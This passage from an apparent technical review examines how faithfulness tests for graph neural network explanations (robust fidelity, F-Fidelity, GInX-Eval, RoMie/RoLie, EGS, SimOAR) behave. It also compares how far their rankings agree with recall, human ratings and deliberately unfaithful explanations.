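Azzolin and colleagues prove that robust Fid+ doesn't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead, set in proportion to the average graph size in the dataset. If the test always deletes two edges from the explanation, it always breaks the house motif when the explanation is the motif alone, but only 42% of the time when the explanation is the whole graph. In an experiment with GSAT, a self-explainable GNN, keeping the top 90% of edges rather than the top 30% raised robust Fid+ only from 18 to 21 on a scale of 0 to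 100, while the score from their fixed-number test fell from 54 to 34.

The number of deletions shouldn't depend on the individual graph either. Azzolin and colleagues describe an explanation with two edges, only one of which matters. A budget of 10% of the graph's edges deletes one of the two if the graph has 10 edges and both if it has 20, so the chance of deleting the relevant edge doubles although the explanation is the same.

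### Edges, nodes and the choice of perturbation

Fang and colleagues summarise SimOAR as repeatedly deleting some nodes outside the explanation, but their algorithm deletes edges. The difference matters for models that rely mainly on which nodes are present. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* includes a dataset where the label depends on whether a graph has more red nodes or more blue ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which don't affect the label. The paper trains self-explainable GNNs to return the green or violet node as their explanation while still classifying accurately, so the explanations are known to be unfaithful.

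Deleting edges doesn't change the colour counts. The paper tested each explanation on 50 changed graphs and rejected it if any of them flipped the prediction. With the changes that robust Fid- allows, this test caught 0% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations, depending on the model. A test that could also remove nodes caught 48% to 49%. Robust Fid- caught 4% to 14% on movie reviews, where the unfaithful explanations were punctuation marks, and 99% on superpixel digits. The paper also classes SimOAR as an edge-deletion test but didn't run it.

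The type of change can also affect comparisons between models. Azzolin and colleagues measured the sufficiency of explanations from three self-explainable GNNs in two ways. One method only deleted edges, and the other could also swap the complement for that of another graph. The top two models scored 81 and 78 when swaps were allowed, but 82 and 84 with deletion only, so their order reversed. The margins of error overlap, so this is a mild example, but it shows that a narrow lead may depend on the choice of perturbation.

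### Stability under small changes is not sufficiency

An explanation is sufficient if it supports the prediction whatever the rest of the graph contains. Deleting a tenth of the rest can't show that an explanation is sufficient. Suppose a model predicts "large" whenever a graph has more than 15 edges. Deleting three edges from a 26-edge graph never changes the prediction, so every explanation, even an empty one, gets a perfect SimOAR score. Redundant evidence has a similar effect, because a few random deletions rarely remove every copy.

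When an explanation misses the real evidence, small changes to the graph also leave most of that evidence in place. In the chlorine example, the explainer returned a carbon–chlorine bond, but the GNN's output depended only on the amino group (0.90 with it, 0.10 without). If the molecule has 30 bonds and SimOAR deletes three of those outside the explanation, the amino group's three bonds all survive in 71% of samples. The wrong explanation scores 0.67, not far below its 0.74 under the generation-based test, while the amino group itself would score 0.90. Without a random baseline, 0.67 may look like a good score.

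Deleting more edges makes the test stricter, but it also brings back the unfamiliar graphs that the method is meant to avoid. In some datasets, even one deletion can produce such a graph. For example, deleting any edge outside the motif in a BA-2Motifs graph splits the graph in two, but the model was trained only on connected graphs.

Some models also react strongly to small changes. Zheng and colleagues describe one Mutagenicity molecule for which deleting about a tenth of the annotated explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.09, while deleting about a tenth of everything else lowered it by 0.30. The annotated explanation therefore had a robust $\text{Fid}_\Delta$ of −0.21. It still scored higher than a deliberately bad explanation, which had −0.30, but the score can't show whether the model uses the rest of the molecule or is merely sensitive to missing bonds. *F-Fidelity* raises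 the same objection to robust fidelity and therefore fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts removed before testing it.

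## Tests that fine-tune or retrain the model

Removal-based tests are unreliable because the model was not trained on graphs with large parts missing. Generation-based tests and small random deletions address this by making the test graphs more like the training graphs. Tests that fine-tune or retrain the model instead keep the reduced graphs and train the model on graphs like them.

Retraining tests come from image classification. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the evaluator deletes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest from every image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Funke and colleagues applied retraining to GNNs, using the node features of Cora, a network of scientific papers. They added up an explainer's feature scores over all training nodes and trained a new GCN on only the top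 features. With ten features chosen by their explainer, Zorro, the new GCN reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 with all 1,433 features.

Ten features evidently carry most of the information about the label. But the new GCN could do well with them even if the original did not rely on them, and this doubt grows the more the tested model differs from the original.

### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random deletions

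F-Fidelity stays closest to the original. Zheng and colleagues copy the trained model and train the copy further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of each input (10% by default). These deletions don't depend on any explanation, so one copy serves for every explainer. The evaluator then computes robust fidelity on the copy, with a cap on the number of deletions. For an input of $n$ elements and an explanation of $s$ elements, the shares deleted from the explanation and from the complement are

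$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta n}{n - s}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. On the 26-edge house graph, a rate of 0.5 would delete three edges from a six-edge explanation or ten from the complement. The cap of 2.6 edges reduces these to two and three, because the method rounds the first number down and the second up. The test graphs are then about as damaged as the graphs in the fine-tuning data.

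The cap also helps penalise oversized explanations, which robust fidelity doesn't do. It works much like the fixed number of deletions that Azzolin and colleagues propose. The test deletes two edges from any explanation of six or more edges, so adding four tree edges to the house lowers the chance of breaking the house from 100% to 87%.

Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that if an explainer ranks elements correctly and equally important elements are interchangeable, Fid+ rises until the explanation includes all of the most important group, and falls once the explanation is large enough. The turning point can therefore indicate the right size for the explanation. In tests on images where a digit filled 10% to 25% of the picture, the digit's size could be read from the curves, but they bent more gradually than the theory predicts.

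### How well F-Fidelity ranks known explanations

The main experiments cover images, sensor readings and text, but not graphs. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation for each input, which gave six versions in a known order of quality. They then correlated the amount of noise with each score. As in the experiments on robust fidelity, the ideal rank correlation is −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−.

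| Data and explainer | Score | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared | Fid+ | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, GradCAM | Fid+ | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, LayerCAM | Fid+ | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, GradCAM | Fid+ | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
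| Boiler sensor readings, Integrated Gradients | Fid- | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

F-Fidelity matches or beats the other tests in every row, although −0.26 is a poor result. ROAR ranks the GradCAM explanations of CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's failures to information leaking through the pattern of deleted pixels and to possible problems in retraining. Another likely reason is that GradCAM marks a compact patch, while noise scatters the deletions across the whole image, which damages more of it.

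The known order also depends on the starting explanation being good. If GradCAM's map were no better than noise, adding noise wouldn't make it worse.

On text, ordinary fidelity was already nearly perfect, probably because the classifiers tolerate missing words. One classifier's accuracy fell only from 82% to 80% when a tenth of the words were missing. A CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 42% when a tenth of the pixels were missing, but stayed at 73% after fine-tuning. Evaluators of GNNs can similarly delete random edges and measure accuracy before deciding whether to fine-tune.

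### GInX-Eval: removing the explanation and retraining

In GInX-Eval, the explanation itself determines what the model trains on. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, run an explainer on every training and test graph and remove the top-ranked share $t$ of the edges. They fine-tune the original GNN on the reduced training graphs, measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, and repeat this for values of $t$ from 0.1 to 0.9:

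$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t)$$

A high score means that the remaining edges couldn't make up for the ones removed. A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first in the ranking:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.8} (1 - t)\left(\text{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\right)$$

Suppose that removing edges lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5 for each of two explainers. EdgeRank is 0.5 if the whole drop comes with the first 10% of edges removed, and 0.1 if it comes only between 80% and 90% removal.

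The six datasets are BA-2Motifs; BA-HouseGrid, whose 2,000 graphs each contain two to five houses or grids; three sets of molecules; and superpixel graphs of the digits 0 and 1. One of the molecular sets is another dataset named "MUTAG", with 2,951 molecules. For comparison, Amara and colleagues added three rankings that need no explainer. "Truth" puts the annotated edges first, "Inverse" puts them last, and "Random" orders the edges at random.

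Without fine-tuning, accuracy on BA-HouseGrid fell under all three rankings, even though Inverse removes only irrelevant edges at first. With fine-tuning, accuracy did not fall under Inverse, but it dropped sharply under Truth after 10% of the edges were removed and began to fall under Random after 20%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removes much of the error caused by unfamiliar graphs.

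Amara and colleagues also use the method to check datasets' ground truths. Removing the annotated edges first (Truth) lowered accuracy, while removing the other edges first (Inverse) did not, so they conclude that the annotations contain information crucial to correct predictions. On the digits, the effect was only about 0.01, and it made no difference which edges were removed first when their weights were set to zero instead of the edges being deleted.

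Removing random edges, however, did about as much damage as removing the annotated ones on every dataset except Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings. A random set usually includes a few edges of the pattern, and losing them may be enough to destroy it. Removing seven random edges from the 26-edge house graph, for example, breaks the house 88% of the time. An explainer can therefore get a high GInX score without finding the annotated edges, even though the annotations may well be informative.

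This makes the ranking of explainers hard to interpret. Gradient-based methods and occlusion, which deletes parts of the input and measures the effect, scored lowest on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer because they scored about as well as Truth and Random and also had high EdgeRank scores, but an explainer that scattered its edges over the graph would do equally well.

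The method needs a separate series of fine-tuning runs for each explainer, and each run takes between 24 and 291 seconds on these datasets. Amara and colleagues therefore propose using it to validate metrics that take less compute, not for routine use.

### RoMie and RoLie: training from scratch

*On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues, 2024) uses two tests that discard the original weights and train a new network. RoMie (Retrain On the Most Important Edges) trains it on only the edges the explainer ranks highest in each graph, and RoLie (Retrain On the Least Important Edges) trains it on only the lowest-ranked edges. Both test the new network on complete graphs. If the explainer is good, RoMie should reach the original accuracy with few edges, while RoLie should need many.

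Success in this test is stronger evidence than failure. If the new network classifies complete graphs well, the edges it trained on must have been predictive. If it does badly, the edges may be uninformative, but training may also have failed, or complete graphs may be too different from the fragments it trained on. Rezaei and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from success, except that they count low RoLie accuracy in an explainer's favour, which is an inference from failure. The same caution applies to GInX-Eval, where a high score always means that the network failed to recover its accuracy.

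On BA-2Motifs with a GCN, GradCAM did well on RoMie but badly on RoLie, because networks trained on either its top-ranked or its low-ranked edges were accurate. GradCAM had marked the motif of one class and left the other class's motif among the low-ranked edges. With two classes, a network needs to detect only one motif and can assign all other graphs to the other class.

To prevent this, Rezaei and colleagues added a third class with a triangle motif. PGExplainer had captured both motifs in the two-class data with a GCN, but it did no better than random edges with three classes. It also missed one of the two motifs when they replaced the GCN with a GIN. Because results changed with the dataset, the architecture and the number of edges, they recommend retraining for comparing explainers on one network, dataset and explanation size, but not as a general benchmark.

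GNNExplainer performed about as well as random edges in most of their experiments, which they count as a failure. In GInX-Eval it also resembles random edges but ranks among the best methods. The two results are compatible because removing scattered edges does a lot of damage, while keeping only those edges rarely preserves a complete motif.

### The Explanation-Generalization Score

Zhang and colleagues change both the model and the data. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is based on the idea that the true causes of a label remain predictive when other properties of the data shift. If an explanation identifies those causes, a network that focuses on them should perform better on unfamiliar data.

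They train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes outside the explanation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_v \left(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\right)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for the rest, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the features of node $v$. The network still receives the whole graph, although the paper describes it as learning exclusively from the explanatory subgraphs. EGS is the percentage by which this guidance improves accuracy on shifted data:

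$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, EGS is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues used two synthetic datasets, with triangles and pentagons as motifs, and two molecular ones. They divided each dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight or the number of motifs, trained on one group and tested on the others. They trained 11,200 models in total, across several such properties, five cross-validation folds, four architectures and ten kinds of training (no guidance, ground-truth guidance and guidance from each of eight explainers).

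In the main results, which use a graph attention network, ground-truth guidance improved accuracy in all 32 cases, by 0.01% to 10.58%. But each figure is the largest of three gains, one for each of the other groups. If guidance had no effect and the three gains were independent noise, the largest would still be positive seven times in eight, or in 28 of the 32 cases. With GIN, guidance lowered accuracy in two cases on one of the molecular datasets.

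EGS also combines explanations before scoring them. It takes the top 30% of nodes from each explanation, finds the connected pattern that occurs most often, and marks every occurrence of that pattern in the graphs. On the triangle data, the pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. All nodes then counted as important, so the penalty had nothing to act on and EGS was zero. Because those zeros result from how the procedure combines explanations, they are little evidence of how good the explainers are.

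On the mutagenicity data, most explainers scored above zero but well below the expert annotations. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave negative scores in two of the four groups.

### Deletions that reveal the label

An explainer has access to the original model's prediction, so the shape of its explanations can reveal the class. Suppose a worthless explainer returns a star-shaped piece of the base tree whenever the model predicts "house", and a path whenever it predicts "cycle". A network trained and tested on these pieces could classify every graph correctly, even though no piece contains any part of a motif.

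When the evaluator removes the explanation instead, the same leak makes a good explainer score poorly. If the explainer correctly marks nitro groups and the evaluator deletes them, the damaged rings show where the groups were. A retrained network can learn to associate these gaps with mutagenicity, so its accuracy hardly falls.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this problem for images with information theory. In graph terms, let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which edges the evaluator deleted, and $G'$ the reduced graph. Then

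$$I(G'; C) = I(G'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid G')$$

The left side is all the information about the class that a retrained network can use. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining edges, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third subtracts the part of the mask's information that the reduced graph doesn't reveal. If a network can reconstruct the mask from the reduced graph, the third term is zero and all of the mask's information is included in the total. In their experiments on images, this leak was significant for popular explainers.

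Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces deleted pixels with a noisy interpolation instead of a fixed value, which makes the gaps harder to detect, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains. A deleted edge has no such intermediate value, so ROAD doesn't carry over directly to graphs. F-Fidelity avoids the leak by fine-tuning on random deletions, which are unrelated to the class. Rezaei and colleagues test on complete graphs, where the shape of a fragment no longer reveals the class.

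Isolated nodes can leak the label too. When Rezaei and colleagues kept only a few edges but left all the nodes, networks could still classify molecules and enzymes from the node features. They report that removing the isolated nodes lowered accuracy from 65% to 17% on MUTAG, the molecule dataset, and from 85% to 65% on the enzyme dataset. The two pairs of figures are probably swapped, since guessing among the six enzyme classes would give 17%.

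Retraining scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR's results depend on processing such as blurring the explanation, which doesn't use the model and so can't add information about it. ROAD doesn't solve this problem.

### Redundant evidence

Removal-based tests are unreliable when a graph contains two house motifs, because deleting one leaves the other. Retraining makes this worse because the new network can also rely on evidence that the original model never used. Amara and colleagues note that accuracy may stay level while correlated edges remain, then drop suddenly when the last one is removed.

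In BA-2Motifs, a house graph has one more edge than a cycle graph. If the evaluator removes seven edges from every graph, house graphs have 19 edges left and cycle graphs have 18. A retrained GNN with a sum readout could then classify every graph by counting edges, so even a perfect explanation would appear to contain nothing important. The networks in GInX-Eval use a maximum readout, which makes counting edges much harder, and their accuracy on the synthetic data fell to chance after many deletions.

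Redundancy causes the opposite error when the evaluator keeps only the explanation. In the chlorine example, the original GNN uses the amino group and ignores chlorine, but every molecule with chlorine also has an amino group. If an explainer wrongly returns the carbon–chlorine bonds, a network trained on them will learn to predict "mutagenic" from chlorine and will be right every time, so the wrong explanation gets a perfect score.

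### A retrained model is a different model

These errors arise because a retrained model shows what a network can learn from the remaining edges, whereas a faithful explanation should describe the original model's decision process. Rezaei and colleagues used GradCAM to explain a GIN on BA-2Motifs, then trained both a GIN and a GCN on the edges it had ranked highest. With 30% of the edges, the GCN was much more accurate than the GIN. The same explanations of the same original model therefore received different scores depending on which architecture was retrained.

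The objection also applies to fine-tuning on random deletions. Suppose the original model classifies BA-2Motifs graphs by counting edges, and the fine-tuning data contain graphs with zero, one or two random deletions in equal numbers. House graphs then have 24 to 26 edges and cycle graphs 23 to 25, so a rule based only on the edge count is right at most two-thirds of the time. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the copy towards detecting motifs, and F-Fidelity may give a high score to an explainer that returns the house, which the original model did not use.

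The theory behind F-Fidelity assumes a change of this kind. Its proof about explanation size treats the fine-tuned copy's accuracy on a reduced input as the probability of the label given what remains. In that ideal case, the calculation does not involve the original model, so an explanation gets the same score whichever rule that model follows.

Zheng and colleagues reply that light fine-tuning changes the model little. Their CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy on complete images went from 73.2% to 73.1%, and its predictions mostly agreed with the original's. Agreement fell as $\beta$ rose, so they recommend a moderate value such as 0.1. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM highlighted similar regions in the original model and the fine-tuned copy. But equal accuracy and matching predictions are weak evidence that two models work the same way, because a model that counts edges and one that detects houses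 agree on every BA-2Motifs graph. Comparing GradCAM maps also assumes that GradCAM is faithful, which is the kind of claim the test is supposed to check. Fine-tuning can also have a larger effect. It raised the accuracy of one classifier of the boiler data on complete inputs from 82% to 86%.

Amara and colleagues argue that only fine-tuning can show whether accuracy fell because informative edges were missing or because the graphs were unfamiliar. That is a good reason to use GInX-Eval to measure information about the label, but it doesn't show that the score reflects the original model. This limitation matters less for EGS, because Zhang and colleagues want to know whether an explanation identifies the causes of the label. For that purpose, a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a shortcut should get a low score.

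For F-Fidelity, an evaluator can test whether fine-tuning has changed the model's rule by giving the original and fine-tuned models graphs on which the candidate rules disagree. In BA-2Motifs, these could be cycle graphs with one extra edge in the base. If the original model classifies them as houses and the fine-tuned copy classifies them as cycles, the copy's fidelity scores don't describe the original.

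## How far the scores agree with one another

Which explainer scores best often depends on the test. To decide which test to trust, researchers need some independent evidence of how good an explanation is.

Most studies check a removal-based or generation-based test against the explanations' overlap with a planted or annotated subgraph, measured by recall or precision. They score the same explanations both ways and compare the rankings. They may rank explainers by average score or rank individual explanations.

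Other studies use volunteers. Wu and colleagues had 70 people each answer ten questions drawn from 32 movie reviews, and Fang and colleagues recruited 100 people for a similar study. In the movie-review study, the six explainers scored between 1.68 and 6.42, but the third, fourth and fifth scored 4.48, 4.26 and 3.93, so a few different answers could have changed their order.

A third option is to damage an explanation by known amounts and see whether its score steadily worsens as the damage increases. The experiments on robust fidelity and F-Fidelity did this.

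### Six explainers on four datasets

Fang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They ranked six explainers by recall and then by four other scores: a removal-based test, DSE (which fills in the rest of the graph), and OAR and SimOAR (which delete a few random edges outside the explanation). One explainer, ReFine, trains on many graphs and then adjusts its explanation for each graph.

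Their measure of agreement is the share of explainer pairs that the test and recall put in the same order:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{sgn}(r_i - r_j) = \text{sgn}(s_i - s_j)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the average recall of explainer $i$, $s_i$ is its average score on the test, and $n$ is the number of explainers. Six explainers form 15 pairs. The paper prints $n(n+1)$ in the denominator, but that would cap the measure at 0.71, and several of the paper's results are higher.

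The figures for the removal-based test on BA3 show how the calculation works:

| Explainer | Recall | Removal score | Printed removal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 88.1% | 35.4% | 3 |
| GradCAM | 84.5% | 37.7% | 4 |
| GNNExplainer | 76.8% | 43.3% | 1 |
| ReFine | 72.9% | 41.2% | 2 |
| PGExplainer | 65.3% | 29.3% | 5 |
| CXPlain | 54.8% | 27.8% | 6 |

In the printed ranks, GNNExplainer and ReFine are above the gradient method and GradCAM on the removal-based test but below them on recall. The removal-based test therefore orders four pairs of methods differently from recall and 11 the same way, so agreement is 11/15, or 0.73.

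Fang and colleagues call this measure the Kendall correlation, but the usual Kendall coefficient subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divides by the total. For BA3 it would be (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. The difference matters because a random ordering averages 0.5 by their measure and 0 by the usual one. Of the 720 ways to order six explainers, 98 agree with recall on at least 11 pairs, so a random ordering would do at least as well as the removal-based test about 14% of the time.

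The full results, as shares of pairs, are:

| Dataset | Removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Digits (MNIST superpixels) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pairs in the right order, of 60 | 37 | 35 | 58 | 53 |

OAR and SimOAR match recall far better than chance, but the other two tests may not beat chance. If we treat the datasets as independent, random orderings would get at least 37 of the 60 pairs right about 11% of the time, and at least 35 about 20% of the time. On the digits, both tests fall below 0.5. For DSE this could still be chance, since 49 of the 720 possible orderings, or about 7%, do at least as badly.

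Four of the 20 printed rankings don't match the printed scores. On BA3, for example, GradCAM has a higher removal score than the gradient method but a lower rank. If we rank by the scores instead, the removal-based test falls from 0.73 to 0.67 on BA3. On the digits, removal and DSE are then tied at 0.27, OAR falls to 0.87 and SimOAR rises to 1.00. The broad result still holds, but small differences between tests mean little. Some scores are also too close to rank reliably. On the digits, the OAR scores are 66.3% for the gradient method, 64.2% for GradCAM and 63.9% for PGExplainer, with margins of 2.5 to 5.3 points.

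The six explainers may also share biases, such as favoring certain shapes, that a new explainer would not have. Fang and colleagues therefore also scored random subgraphs with varying recall. The OAR and SimOAR scores followed recall closely, but the removal and DSE scores fell as recall rose among subgraphs with high recall.

#### Comparing the tests directly

The same published scores also show how often the tests agree with one another, whether or not recall is right. For any two tests, the table gives the number of pairs, out of 60, that both put in the same order. It uses the scores rather than the printed ranks, so the recall row differs slightly from the totals above.

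| | Removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 35 | 36 | 57 | 54 |
| Removal | – | 37 | 36 | 31 |
| DSE | | – | 39 | 34 |
| OAR | | | – | 51 |

We would expect 30 agreements by chance. Only OAR and SimOAR, which are nearly the same test, clearly agree. On the digits, removal and OAR agree on only four of 15 pairs of explainers, so switching between the two tests would reverse most conclusions about which explainer is better.

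Removal and DSE both disagree with recall on the digits, but they agree with each other on only seven of the 15 pairs there. They should agree more often if both measure the model's decision process correctly, so their disagreement with recall doesn't necessarily mean that recall is wrong.

### Two opposite results for DSE

DSE's poor result on the digits contradicts the study that introduced DSE. Wu and colleagues reported a Spearman rank correlation of 0.943 between DSE and precision on the same dataset, but the ranks that Fang and colleagues printed give a correlation of −0.77 between DSE and recall. The two papers share three authors, so a dispute between rival groups doesn't explain the contradiction.

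The studies differ in several ways. One uses precision as its reference and the other uses recall. Each also includes two explainers that the other leaves out: PGMExplainer and Causal Screening in the earlier study, PGExplainer and ReFine in the later one. The four explainers they share help to narrow down the cause:

| Explainer | Precision (Wu) | DSE (Wu) | Recall (Fang) | DSE (Fang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
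| GNNExplainer | 57.8% | 12.3% | 54.6% | 14.0% |
| Gradient | 33.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% | 30.4% |
| GradCAM | 31.4% | 11.5% | 44.4% | 29.2% |
| CXPlain | 11.1% | 10.8% | 39.0% | 23.0% |

Precision and recall rank these explainers almost identically, with GNNExplainer first and CXPlain last. The choice of precision or recall as the reference therefore can't explain the contradiction between the two studies, and neither can the explainers that only one study used. The DSE scores themselves changed, ranking GNNExplainer first in one study and last in the other.

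The likely causes are differences in the GNN, the number of edges in each explanation, and the generator. Wu and colleagues explained a spline-based GNN, which uses the positions of neighbouring nodes, and kept 20% of the edges. The two studies also report different removal scores for the gradient method (17.6% and 21.3%). That test needs no generator, so the model, the explanations or the test graphs must have differed, whether or not the generator did. The correlation of 0.943 came from a single set-up, and DSE's ranking evidently doesn't carry over to another.

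### What agreement with recall can prove

Researchers develop faithfulness tests largely because recall may not accurately measure how well an explanation reflects the model. If they then choose the test that agrees best with recall, they rely on the assumption the test was meant to avoid, that recall is accurate.

Agreement with recall is a poor way to judge a test of faithfulness. For example, an edge-counting GNN on BA-2Motifs treats every edge equally, so a perfect test of faithfulness would give all explanations of the same size the same score. A test that only computed recall under another name would match recall on every pair of explainers. It would therefore rank above the perfect test, even though it doesn't measure faithfulness.

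Fang and colleagues stress that OAR doesn't use ground truth, and that they use ground truth only to compare tests. This answers the complaint that OAR needs annotations, but it doesn't answer the objection that their comparison depends on them.

OAR's agreement with recall on BA3 is still evidence that the GNN responds to the planted motifs and that OAR detects this response. OAR has no access to the motifs and computes its scores by running the model on altered graphs. If the GNN had only counted edges, OAR would have given explanations of equal size the same score and could not have matched recall on all 15 pairs. OAR and SimOAR also agree with recall more often than with each other, as we would expect if recall were close to the truth for these models and each test added its own error.

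Poor agreement is harder to interpret. When the removal-based test disagrees with recall on the digits, the test may be wrong because the fragments are out of distribution. But the GNN may also rely on the empty space around a digit, which would make recall the wrong reference. Agreement is also less informative if the developers tuned the test's settings, such as the share of edges to delete, until the scores matched recall.

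Recall also doesn't fall when an explanation includes extra edges, so comparing a test with recall can't show whether the test penalises irrelevant edges. Azzolin and colleagues prove that ordinary Fid+, like robust Fid+, doesn't penalise them. In their simplest case, a one-layer GNN classifies the node at one end of a chain, so only the edge next to that node matters. Deleting that edge alone changes the prediction as much as deleting the whole chain, so Fid+ gives both explanations the same score.

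Neither human ratings nor experiments with degraded explanations can establish on their own that an explanation is faithful to the model. Ratings measure what convinces people, not what the model used. Experiments with degraded explanations assume that the original explanation was faithful, which researchers usually justify by appeal to ground truth or to an explainer they trust.

### Plausibility and fidelity across architectures

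A study can also compare overlap with fidelity without assuming that either is correct. Longa and colleagues did this for twelve explainers and eight architectures on six datasets. They measured overlap, or plausibility, as AUROC over nodes. For graph classification, they measured fidelity with the same harmonic mean as the characterization score, after averaging each component over 99 cut-offs of the explainer's mask. They analysed only correct predictions from models with at least 95% training accuracy.

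On the Grid dataset, where the task is to detect a three-by-three grid, the best combinations of model and explainer did well on both plausibility and fidelity. On Grid-House, the two measures rose together for positive graphs, which contain both a grid and a house. For negative graphs, which contain only one of the two motifs, high plausibility came with low fidelity and vice versa.

This is probably because the models predicted the negative class by default, as DT+GNN did with cycle graphs. A graph with only a house is then negative because it has no grid, and no subgraph can show that absence. Explainers that returned the lone motif matched the annotation but scored poorly on fidelity. Those with high fidelity returned part of the motif and part of the random base graph.

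The same behaviour appeared on House-Color, where the two classes differ only in whether one house is entirely blue or entirely green. For each combination of model and explainer, at most one class scored well on both measures. Some models seem to have learned the blue house and others the green one. Averaging the scores over both classes would hide this.

The Stars dataset is harder to interpret. Models must tell whether a graph contains one star-shaped motif, two, or more than two. Longa and colleagues gave the trained models only the stars, without the random graph that normally surrounds them. Every model predicted "three or four stars", even for a single star. An explainer that returned exactly the planted stars would therefore have low fidelity on the other two classes.

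They conclude that the stars alone don't determine the models' predictions. That is true when the rest of the graph is removed, but it doesn't show how the models classify complete graphs. Their models for this task add up the node states, so removing most of the nodes shrinks the total passed to the final layers. The models may count stars correctly in full graphs and fail only on these small, disconnected ones.

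For node classification, plausibility and fidelity were largely unrelated. On BA-Shapes, many explanations had a plausibility close to 1 but a fidelity below about 0.7. Longa and colleagues suggest that a few missing house edges may change the prediction. On Infection, leaving out one node can break the path from an infected node to the target. Fidelity here measures only whether the explanation is sufficient, which favours larger explanations.

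In node classification, the ranking of architectures also depends on the measure. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, was the easiest to explain by plausibility, while GIN was the easiest by fidelity. In graph classification, GCN was the easiest to explain and GIN the hardest by both measures. But these rankings use only the best-explained class of each dataset, so they leave out the default classes, where the measures conflict most.

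Longa and colleagues recommend treating a gap between plausibility and fidelity as a sign that the model learned something other than the annotated pattern. The negative graphs in Grid-House support this. The stars show that a gap can also come from testing the model on unfamiliar graphs. It is therefore better to test the model on altered full graphs before drawing a conclusion about it from a gap.

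### Explanations known to be unfaithful

Another way to avoid relying on recall is to test the metrics on explanations that are certain to misdescribe the model. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* produces such explanations with self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier makes the prediction from it.

In RBGV, its dataset, each graph is labelled by whether it has more red or blue nodes. The extractor can count the colours itself, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to recognise which node it received for the model to always be right. When there are more blue nodes, the user sees a violet node as the reason for the prediction, although every graph has one.

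The classifier depends on the violet node, but the extractor chose that node by counting red and blue nodes. The explanation therefore does not show what the model as a whole used.

The paper trains three self-explainable GNNs to do this on RBGV and three realistic datasets. An extra term in the training loss pushes the scores of chosen uninformative nodes towards 1 and those of all other nodes towards 0. The chosen nodes are background pixels in the digits and punctuation marks in the movie reviews. In most cases accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its level under normal training, and it rose for two models on the digits.

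A good test should reject these explanations. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if any change it tries flips the prediction, and Fid+ rejects one if removing it leaves the prediction the same. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages rejected across the three models.

| Test | Change to the graph | RBGV | Digits | MUTAG | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | delete everything else | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
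| Fid+ | delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid- | delete random edges elsewhere | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Complement swap | attach the explanation to the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | keep the explanation and any part of the rest | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Each of the first four tests misses most of the unfaithful explanations on at least one dataset. They also fail on different datasets. On MUTAG, swapping the complement detects 99% of the unfaithful explanations and Fid+ detects at most 5%, but on RBGV Fid+ detects more than swapping does.

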